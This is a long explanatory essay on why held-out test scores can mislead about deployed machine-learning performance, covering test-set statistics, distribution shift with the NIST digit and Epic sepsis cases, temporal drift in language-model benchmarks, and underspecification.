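# Why held-out test scores fail to predict how AI systems behave in deployment, and how developers' incentives shape evaluation

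## What training, validation and test sets are for

A held-out test set is a set of examples that developers don't use to build a machine-learning model, but use to score it once it is finished. The model's average performance on those examples, called the held-out score, estimates how well it will do on new data. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", which is to split data into a part for training and a part for testing. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new algorithm now depends largely on whether it beats the best earlier result on a shared test.

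The test-set estimate is accurate for real use only if the data there resemble the held-out data, and often they do not. Developers also test models to choose between them and to become confident enough to release one, and they can do both without listing the ways the model fails.

### One model and three sets of data

Suppose a government agency wants a program to read handwritten digits on forms. The agency has 70,000 images of single digits, and a clerk has recorded which digit each image shows. The developers shuffle the images and divide them into a training set of 50,000, a validation set of 10,000 and a held-out test set of 10,000.

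A fitting procedure uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that turn an image into an answer) until its answers agree with the clerk's labels as often as possible. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 paper by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories, describes a neural network for this task with about 60,000 parameters. This stage usually produces several fitted models. Their error on the training images is a poor guide to their error on new ones. For example, a nearest-neighbour program stores every training image and gives each new image the label of the closest stored image. It makes no mistakes on the training set, because the closest stored image to each training image is that image itself.

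The developers use the validation set to choose a model and its settings. They might train a small network and a large one, or try the nearest-neighbour program with one neighbour and with three, and keep whichever version makes the fewest mistakes on the 10,000 validation images.

When developers pick the model with the lowest validation error, that figure will tend to be too low, because they are partly selecting for luck. Suppose twenty candidates all have a true error rate of 3% and make their mistakes independently. On 10,000 images, chance gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 0.17 percentage points, and the lowest of the twenty will typically be near 2.7%. Developers who reported that figure would understate the chosen model's error rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

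So the developers score the chosen model on the test set, which has not influenced the model or the choice of it so far. The agency uses that score to decide whether the program is good enough to use. If the developers dislike the result, go back to change the settings and score again, the test set has become a second validation set, and luck starts to inflate its scores in the same way.

### The error rate that a test set estimates

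Stating exactly what the test score estimates requires the idea of a distribution. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) recount how statisticians of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries began to model populations as probability distributions. Machine learning researchers adopted the practice from statistics. In the digit example, a distribution P assigns a probability to every pair of image and correct label that the source of the forms could produce. Each example in the agency's collection counts as one random draw from P.

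Write f for the model and ℓ for the loss, a number that measures how bad an answer is. For digits the loss can simply be 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The risk of the model is its expected loss on a fresh draw:

R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is the image and Y the correct label. With the 0-or-1 loss, R_P(f) is the error rate that the model would show on an endless supply of digits from P. Nobody has an endless supply, so the developers take the average over the n examples in the test set:

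R̂(f) = (1/n) × the sum of ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n examples

If the model misreads 230 of 10,000 test images, R̂(f) is 2.3%. The estimate is unbiased: over many test sets from P, its average would equal R_P(f). Any single test set will miss by some amount, and Hoeffding's bound, which takes its name from the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, limits how often the miss is large. For a loss between 0 and 1,

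Pr(|R̂(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives the margin that holds with 95% confidence, t = √(ln(40) / 2n). With n = 10,000, t is about 0.0136, so the measured error lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error in at least 19 out of 20 test sets. For a measured error of 2.3%, the 95% confidence interval for the true error is about 0.9% to 3.7%.

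R-bloggers' *What is a Good Test Set Size?* (2021) rearranges the formula to find how many examples a desired margin of error requires, and points out that the answer does not depend on the size of the training set or the number of input variables. The complexity of the model does not affect it either, so the same 10,000 examples give the same margin for a linear rule and an enormous neural network. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

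Since the bound has to hold for every possible error rate, it is loose when errors are rare. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) use the common approximation R̂ ± 2√(R̂(1 − R̂)/n), which gives 1% ± 0.2% for a 1% error rate on 10,000 digits. In early work at AT&T, LeCun and colleagues stopped trusting their test set of 2,007 digits to settle comparisons once their systems made only about 60 mistakes, or 3%. For that result, the approximation gives a margin of almost 0.8 percentage points either way.

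### From the test set to use

Hoeffding's bound holds only if the test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Ten thousand digits from a single clerk would break this condition, since they would mostly measure how well the program reads that clerk's handwriting. *What Size Test Set Gives Good Error Rate Estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and Schwartz, 1998) recommends testing character readers that have an error rate of about 1% on at least 10,000 statistically independent characters, which testers could get by taking 100 from each of 100 writers.

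The model must also be fixed before anyone scores it. A Google post on machine-learning competitions explains that if a team changes its model in response to a held-out score, the model then depends on the held-out data, and the standard guarantee no longer holds.

Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee concerns P and nothing else. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe it as a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data drawn from P. The agency wants to know something different, namely how often the program will misread the forms that the public sends in next year. Call the distribution of those images and their correct labels Q, the deployment distribution. The error that matters to the agency is R_Q(f), and its distance from the measured error splits into two parts:

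R_Q(f) − R̂(f) = (R_Q(f) − R_P(f)) + (R_P(f) − R̂(f))

Hoeffding's bound limits R_P(f) − R̂(f), which tends to shrink as the test set grows, but adding even a million more digits from the old source would not change R_Q(f) − R_P(f). To predict the model's error rate in use from its test result, the developers must also assume that P and Q match, or at least that the model errs equally often on both. Any difference between P and Q is called distribution shift. The held-out examples cannot rule it out by themselves, because they all come from P.

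### The NIST competition and MNIST

In the late 1980s the US Census Bureau, which had heard for almost three decades that machines would soon read handwriting, asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to help check such claims. *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues, 1992) describes the competition the two agencies then ran. Twenty-nine groups from North America and Europe received a disc with over 300,000 images of single handwritten characters, which they could use for training, and later a second disc of unlabelled characters as the test. Twenty-six groups returned answers, from more than 45 systems.

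Many competitors had set aside part of the training disc as a validation set and measured an error rate below 1% on it. LeCun and colleagues recall that these competitors were distressed to do much worse on the test disc. AT&T's four entries misread between 3.2% and 4.8% of the test digits, and about half of all the systems misread more than 5%. The digits were legible enough that a person who read the first 10,000 got only 1.57% wrong.

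The explanation was that Census Bureau field workers had written the training characters, while high-school students had written the test characters as a short exercise in class. Patrick Grother of NIST measured the effect for the conference report. He selected 500 writers from each source, stored digits from 450 of them in a variant of the nearest-neighbour program, and tested it on blocks of 50 writers whose digits were not stored.

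| Writers of the stored digits | Error on census workers' digits | Error on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Census workers | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students | 3.5% | 3.8% |

Grother had not tuned this classifier much and regarded the absolute error rates as irrelevant, so only the comparisons matter. A developer with only the census workers' digits would have measured an error rate of 1.7% and then seen 6.8% on the students' digits. Sampling error cannot account for that rise of 5.1 points. The study had 53,449 digits from census workers, and for a fixed model and that many independent examples, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.6 points. The bottom row shows that a shift does not always do harm. A program built from the students' digits did about as well on the census workers' digits as on the students' own, presumably because the students' writing was varied enough to include most of the ways the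 census workers wrote.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The census digits came from the 2,100 of 3,400 field workers who returned the form, while the students had no choice about taking part. Students more often wrote a seven with a bar through it, and when Kodak added barred sevens to its training data, its error on the test digits fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. The software that cut the forms into single characters may also have contributed. NIST had used a version on the census workers' forms that failed on many more characters, and if it failed on the messiest ones, it removed hard cases before anyone could train or test on them.

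The students were probably the better sample for the Census Bureau's purposes because, according to the report, their attitude was closer to that of the general public filling in a census form. If so, the validation scores below 1% came from the less representative of the two groups.

LeCun and colleagues also had a technical objection to the arrangement. Their methods matched a model's capacity (roughly, its number of free parameters) to the training data, which made little sense if the test data followed another distribution. They therefore mixed the two sources, putting the digits of 250 students into a new training set and those of the other 250 into a new test set, then filling each up to 60,000 with census workers' digits. For their experiments they kept 10,000 of the test images. The result was MNIST, short for Modified NIST, which became one of the most familiar datasets in machine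 learning. It had no validation set, and *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) links this to a tendency to tune on the test images.

The mixing made the test set match the training set, but it didn't make either match any particular use. Yadav and Bottou, who traced the images back to their writers, found that 5,001 of the 10,000 test digits came from students and 4,999 from 48 census workers. An MNIST score therefore estimates the error for a population that is half students and half Census Bureau employees. Forty-eight writers is a small sample of employees, but their images are so clean that they add little to the total error. Going by Grother's figures, his program built from census workers' digits would have an error rate of 1.7% on forms like theirs, about 4.3% on an even mix and 6.8% on students' forms alone.

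An older AT&T dataset had been closer to real use. LeCun and colleagues started with 1,200 digits written by twelve friends, but dropped them as too easy because recognizers soon passed 99% accuracy. They then obtained real handwritten ZIP codes through the US Postal Service, and a program split these into digits, sometimes badly. The researchers removed the worst fragments from the training set but left them in the test set, where they made up about 2% of the images and limited the accuracy any system could reach. Wilkinson and colleagues similarly advised buyers to "use your own application-specific data" and test in a realistic setting.

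*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) opens with the NIST story. The paper is about large language models, which developers train and test on text from past years and then release to people who write in later years. LeCun and colleagues could repair their split because they already had digits from both groups of writers, but a developer who tests a language model today has no text from next year to mix in.

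## How deployment data come to differ from test data

A year after a language model is tested, its users may ask about different subjects, or the right answers to old questions may have changed. Developers can sometimes correct a held-out score for a change of subjects, because they can count the incoming questions on each subject. They need new labels to correct for a change in the right answers.

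### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write p(x, y) for the probability that the test distribution P assigns to an input x with correct label y, and q(x, y) for the probability under the deployment distribution Q. The rules of probability give two ways to split p(x, y) into factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common the input is, and p(y | x) is how probable the label is for that input. In the other product, p(y) is how common the label is, and p(x | y) is how common the input is among inputs with that label. If P and Q differ, at least one factor in each product must differ. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023) lists the cases in which one factor changes and the other stays fixed.

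"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Under covariate shift, q(x) differs from p(x) but q(y | x) = p(y | x), so the mix of inputs changes while each input keeps its correct label. For example, a company might build a speech recognizer from American recordings and sell it in India. The accents are different, but every recording still has one correct transcript. Piratla cites a comparison in which leading recognizers had a word error rate of 4% on American English and between 11% and 55% on Indian English. The NIST shift was mostly covariate shift, since the correct label for a barred seven doesn't depend on who wrote it.

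Under label shift, q(y) differs from p(y) but q(x | y) = p(x | y). Flu is more common in January than in July, yet it causes the same cough and fever in both months. A person with a cough is therefore more likely to have flu in January.

Under concept shift, q(y | x) differs from p(y | x) while q(x) = p(x). The inputs are distributed as before, but their correct labels have changed. For example, if a program estimates the price of a flat from its size and address and prices then rise by a fifth, its estimates will be too low even if the flats on the market are the same as before.

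Real changes often combine these kinds of shift. Covariate shift can change a model's accuracy because models make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. Sometimes this happens because they rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the collected data but not in general.

### The same model with a different mix of cases

Suppose a car maker tests a program that decides whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. In the test set 90% of the images show daylight, where the program errs 2% of the time, and 10% show night, where it errs 20% of the time. The overall test error is

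0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

If customers drive equally often by day and by night, the error in use is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

The program is as accurate on each kind of image as it was in the test, but its overall error rate nearly triples because the hard kind has become more common.

Label shift can leave the error rate untouched and still make a system much less useful. Consider a detector for some disease with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the people who have the disease) and a specificity of 90% (it leaves 90% of the others alone). Both figures depend only on p(x | y), so label shift does not alter them. Precision, the share of flagged people who really have the disease, also depends on the prevalence π:

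precision = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Suppose a detector misses 10% of people with a disease and wrongly flags 10% of people without it. In a test set where half the people have the disease, its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. In a clinic where 2% have it, 1,000 visitors include 20 people with the disease, of whom the detector flags 18, and 980 without it, of whom it flags 98. Precision there is 18/116, or about 16%, so more than five in six alarms are false, even though the error rate is still 10%, as it was in the test. Developers create this shift themselves when they fill half of a test set with sick people to have enough of them to study.

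### Reweighting the test set

If developers know how the mix will change, they can correct the test score. The risk in use is a sum over all possible examples, and multiplying and dividing each term by p(x, y) turns it into an average over the test distribution:

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x, y) ℓ(f(x), y) = Σ p(x, y) [q(x, y) / p(x, y)] ℓ(f(x), y) = E_P[(q(X, Y) / p(X, Y)) ℓ(f(X), Y)]

To reflect performance in deployment, a test score must weight each example, with input x and label y, by the ratio of its probability in deployment, q(x, y), to its probability in the test, p(x, y). Under covariate shift this weight is q(x)/p(x), which developers can estimate from unlabelled inputs. Under label shift it is q(y)/p(y). Under concept shift it is q(y | x)/p(y | x), which nobody can estimate without labels from deployment.

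In the pedestrian example, a daylight image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a night image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20%, or the correct 11%. The correction makes the estimate less precise, because a tenth of the images now supplies half of it. By a standard approximation, 10,000 test images with these weights give the same precision as about 3,600 drawn from the deployment mix. If only ten of the 10,000 were night images, the full set would give the same precision as about 40.

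If the test contained no night images, p would be zero where q is not, and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Daylight images, which make up half of those in use, would contribute 1 percentage point to the overall error, and night images could contribute anywhere from 0 to 50, so the developers would know only that the error lies between 1% and 51%. Reweighting also assumes that night images in the test resemble night images in use. If the testers photographed lit streets and the customers drive on dark country roads, the 20% is wrong.

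### An upper limit on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit that does not require any weights. It applies to models that choose between two answers. Let H be the set of models that a training procedure could return, such as one network with every possible setting of its parameters. For every model f in H,

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½d(P, Q) + λ

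The error in deployment is at most the test error plus two terms. The first, ½d(P, Q), measures how differently the models in H can behave on test and deployment inputs. It is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in H, between the share of test inputs on which the two models disagree and the share of deployment inputs on which they disagree. The second, λ, is the lowest combined test and deployment error, R_P(h) + R_Q(h), of any single model h in H.

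To prove the bound, let h be the model that attains λ. Wherever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or f and h disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h) plus the rate at which f and h disagree in use. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on test inputs by at most ½d(P, Q). On test inputs, f and h can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_P(f) + R_P(h). Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

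Developers can estimate ½d(P, Q) from unlabelled inputs, but estimating λ requires labels from deployment. Concept shift makes λ large, because no single model can do well on both distributions if the same inputs have different correct answers. The bound is also loose for flexible models. In the pedestrian example, H may well contain two models that agree on every daylight image and disagree on every night image. They disagree on 10% of the test images and 50% of the deployment images, so ½d(P, Q) is at least 0.4 and the bound is at least 43.8%, although the true figure is 11%. The bound is more useful for showing what developers have to assume than for forecasting.

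### Selective collection and data that react to the model

Many shifts begin with the way people gather data. Suppose Q describes every case that a system will meet, and the collectors keep each case with probability s(x, y). The collected data then follow

p(x, y) = q(x, y) s(x, y) / c

where c is the overall share that they keep. If s depends only on the input, the result is covariate shift, and if it depends only on the label, the result is label shift. If it depends on both, p(y | x) can differ from q(y | x) as well. A bank learns whether people repay only when it lends to them, so s is zero for the applicants it turned down. No reweighting of its loan records can tell it how a more generous model would do with those people.

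The way data are collected can also change while the source stays much the same. Thomas and colleagues studied three sets of training text drawn from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and found that the mix of subjects changed most sharply in 2017. That year, Common Crawl began collecting pages within two links of a million popular sites, and the number of distinct hosts doubled in one set and tripled in the other two. Some of the apparent change in the web therefore came from how Common Crawl collected pages.

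Other shifts begin with the model. If a navigation app predicts that a side street will be empty and sends its users there, the street fills up. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replace the fixed distribution Q with D(θ), the distribution that arises once developers have released a model with parameters θ. The error that matters is then the performative risk:

PR(θ) = E_D(θ)[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y)]

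Test data collected before release reflect conditions under an earlier model, or under no model. Developers usually respond by retraining on fresh data, but the new model changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if the data distribution changes slowly enough with the model's parameters and the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). Neural networks generally don't meet the convexity condition. Even when retraining converges, the final model is only the best one for the data it produces. A different model might produce easier data and so have a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data its own deployment produces.

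### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US vendor of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and it became a well-known case for external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a site, period or population that wasn't used to build it.

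*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had calculated a score every 15 minutes. The researchers later identified sepsis in 2,552 hospitalizations (7%), using federal surveillance criteria and diagnostic codes backed by clinical signs. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67%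 of sepsis cases. About 12% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Much of the gap came from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a different definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis. Epic and the Michigan team had labeled similar records differently. This is concept shift, as defined above, and it could have occurred even if their patients had been identical.

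According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that should precede real use, and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases. The point about tuning is fair, but the threshold cannot explain an AUC of 0.63, because the AUC does not depend on any one threshold. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. Epic added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit, but it would have taken about 38 alerts for each such patient.

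A later Michigan study found that the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on which scores were counted. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, the model identified high-risk patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' own belief that a patient might have sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. Across external validations, the first version's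 AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It learns from each hospital's own records and uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes Epic as saying that this definition did not exist when the company developed the first model. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For each system, they chose the alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

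| Health system | Sepsis incidence | AUC | Threshold | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time its claim was about right overall. The second version beat the first at every site; the first had scored between 0.65 and 0.84. But no hospital could have predicted its own results from Epic's range. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC and specificity but only middling precision, because sepsis was rare there. With Oregon's incidence and the same sensitivity and specificity, its precision would have been about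 51%.

The four-site study also had selection problems. The new version is unreliable in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that window. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The model may also have influenced the labels used to test it. Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected when clinicians order cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers had reason to think this effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels and all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version.

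### How language-model scores age

For language models, time is the easiest source of shift to study because so much text has a date. Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small model on web text from each year and tested it on text from every year. The further apart the two years were, the worse a model did compared with one trained on text from the test year. The gap was larger when the training text was older than the test text, which is the situation developers face.

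They then scored 19 configurations of open models (13 models, six of which they also ran in a reasoning mode) on 12 dated datasets, including patents, court decisions, medical abstracts and reports of software flaws. When they used a model's score on one year's examples to predict its score on a later year's, the errors grew steadily as the gap widened from one year to eight. Scores could rise or fall on newer data. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news but worse at matching citations in more recent scientific papers, so developers cannot correct an old score by deducting a fixed amount for each year.

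Relying on a benchmark that pools examples from many years amounts to predicting that next year's score will equal the average of all past scores. Thomas and colleagues compared this prediction with one based only on the latest score and with one from Chronos-2, a general-purpose time-series forecasting model.

| Forecast | Average error for the next year | Average error for the next month |
|---|---|---|
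| Average of all past scores | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |
| Latest score only | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 points | 1.3 points |

For yearly forecasts, nearly all of the gain comes from discarding old results, which takes no extra work. The forecasting model, Chronos-2, helps more with monthly forecasts, presumably because it smooths the noise in a single month's score. The gains of about one percentage point are modest, but they can change which model looks best. In one task, sorting scientific papers by subject from their titles, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest pooled average in all 11 years tested, although a version of Qwen3-32B was the best model in ten of them.

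Scores on coding problems became outdated much faster. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that adds new programming problems over time, month-old results differed from the next month's score by about 8 points, and year-old results by about 19. Some of this difference might come from models having seen the older problems in training. Thomas and colleagues checked by using only problems published after each model's training data ended. Predictions based on the latest score still had an average error 39% lower than those based on the pooled average.

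These datasets keep the task fixed and vary only the date, but real users also change what they ask for. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They grouped the opening prompts by period, by place and by type of user (how early people joined and how much they wrote). They then fine-tuned three small open models on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. In each of 192 pairings, they compared a model tuned this way with an "oracle", the same base model tuned on prompts from the test group, and GPT-4o judged which gave the better answer.

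| What differed | Similarity of prompts (random samples: 0.96) | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarize these results as an average performance loss of 73%. That figure is how often a model lost to a rival with better-matched training data, not a drop in quality from a held-out score. The disadvantage was slight for models tuned on earlier months. The large losses across types of user seem inconsistent with the similarity scores, in which prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different periods. The study's design may explain part of this, because a model tuned on earlier months shared much of its source material with its rival, while models tuned on different user groups did not. Language may have contributed to the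 losses across places, since one of the sample prompts from Paris is in French even though the researchers had filtered the data for English. The study is good evidence that prompts differ between groups of users, but weaker evidence of how much worse a deployed model becomes, because it relies on a single automated judge.

### Splitting by date, site or user

Developers can bring some of these shifts into the test by choosing carefully what to hold out. Rachel Thomas (2017), in *How (and why) to create a good validation set*, blames many failures after release on random splits and gives examples from public competitions. In one, competitors had to build a program that recognizes distracted drivers, using data with several photographs of each person. A random split could put one picture of a man drinking soda in the training set and a near-copy in the validation set, so the model would score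 higher than it would on drivers it had never seen. Holding out every picture of certain drivers avoids this. In a contest to identify fish caught at sea, the equivalent was to hold out whole boats. In a third, competitors had to forecast 16 days of a grocery chain's sales from records ending on 15 August 2017, so she suggests training on data up to the end of July and validating on the first half of August.

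The same reasoning applies to hospitals, where holding out whole sites imitates a sale to a new customer. The independent unit is then the hospital, which makes the effective sample much smaller. The four-site study of Epic's second version had 227,091 encounters, but for predicting the average result across hospitals it is closer to a sample of four. With n = 4, Hoeffding's margin for a measure between 0 and 1 is about 0.68, which is too wide to be useful. The observed range of AUCs, from 0.82 to 0.92, is a better guide to the next hospital if it resembles those four.

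Developers also have to know which difference the test data should imitate. Rachel Thomas notes that this is sometimes unclear, for example when nobody has recorded which regions a set of satellite images covers. A split by date tests a model against the changes that happened between two past periods, but the next period may bring a kind of change that the records don't contain. Replaying recent traffic through a new model shortens the gap in time but doesn't close it. No split of old data can reproduce the effects of a model that nobody has released yet. Records from a hospital that has never used sepsis alerts don't show which tests its doctors would order after seeing one.

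## What a held-out score says about new data

A model that clearly beats another on a held-out test set will usually also beat it on new data of the same general kind. The test is much less useful for predicting how accurate either model will be on that data. Two models with almost the same held-out score may still perform very differently after release.

The experiments behind these claims can seem to conflict because they compared models across different ranges of held-out scores. In some, the scores ranged from poor to excellent, and researchers could predict a model's accuracy on new photographs almost exactly from its score. In others, the networks had nearly identical scores, but their accuracy on altered images differed by many percentage points.

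### Shortcuts and underspecification

Doctors sometimes draw in surgical ink around a skin lesion that they think is cancerous. D'Amour and colleagues cite a neural network for diagnosing lesions that relied heavily on these marks. The marks are a good clue in old photographs because they record a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that the photograph doesn't show. But they are a shortcut, because a program that helps doctors reach a diagnosis will mostly see lesions that nobody has marked yet.

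Suppose half the lesions in a collection of photographs are cancerous, and doctors have marked 90% of the cancerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones with ink. Model A uses only the lesion's appearance and is right 85% of the time. Model B uses only the ink and is right 90% of the time. On photographs without ink, A is still right 85% of the time, but B classifies every lesion as harmless, so it misses every cancer and is right only 50% of the time. Developers who chose by held-out score would pick B. If the two clues' errors are independent, a model that used both would have the same problem, because it would get its best held-out score by following the ink whenever the clues disagreed.

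D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. The collected data conflict with the intended use, so a model that ignores the shortcut cannot get the best held-out score.

Now suppose the doctors had marked 85% of the cancerous lesions and 15% of the harmless ones. A and B would both score 85%, and so would a model that used both clues, however it settled disagreements between them. On photographs without ink, A would still be right 85% of the time and B 50%, but the held-out data would give developers no reason to prefer A. This is underspecification, in which a training pipeline can return many models with equal held-out scores that behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of models whose error on the original distribution is close to the lowest possible. If A and B are both in F*, arbitrary details of the training run determine which one the developers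 get.

In the structural case, developers have to give up five points of held-out accuracy to avoid the shortcut. In the underspecified case, avoiding it doesn't lower held-out accuracy, but developers need information besides the held-out score to know that they should avoid it.

Even a model with two parameters can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of epidemics in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D per day. We can estimate that difference from case counts in those weeks, but not β or D separately. If the rate is 0.1, then β = 0.6 with D = 2 fits the counts as well as β = 0.15 with D = 20. By the standard formula, 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second. Holding out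 some of the early counts as a test set would not show which version is right, since both would predict them equally well.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

To test whether real systems have this problem, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only something that should not matter, usually the random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. The researchers checked that the models had nearly equal held-out scores, then ran stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe one required behaviour.

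For computer vision, they used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on another very large image collection. Some stress tests used corrupted ImageNet photographs, such as pixelated ones. Another used ObjectNet, a set of crowdsourced photographs of familiar objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy of each group, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

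| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If the copies' accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 ResNets would typically be about half a percentage point apart on ordinary images and 11 points apart on pixelated ones. A developer who trained one network and measured 75.9% would not know whether it was one of the copies that did well on pixelated images or one that did badly. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation among the copies between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on corrupted ones, though with only 50 networks they could have missed a weak one.

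The corruptions were at their strongest setting, and the seed mattered much less on some other tests. ResNet-50 lost 50 points on ObjectNet, but copies trained with different seeds lost almost the same amount, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A large fall in accuracy is therefore not in itself a sign of underspecification. The copies did make different mistakes. Two ResNets disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes, partly because networks that are wrong more often have more ways to disagree.

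BiT also beat ResNet-50 in every row. A developer who used the ordinary ImageNet score to choose between them would have picked the better type of network for all five stress tests, but could not have used it to pick the best copy of either type.

### Stratified, shifted and contrastive stress tests

A stratified test, one of three kinds of stress test that D'Amour and colleagues distinguish, divides an existing test set by some feature and scores each part. They tried this on ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions, dividing the photographs by skin type. For the fourth of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from light to dark, accuracy varied between copies by more than they would expect from chance (p = 0.03, on 798 images). Chance could explain the variation for the other three types they tested. The result for the fourth type is weak evidence, because four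 independent tests would produce at least one result this extreme about 11% of the time by chance. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

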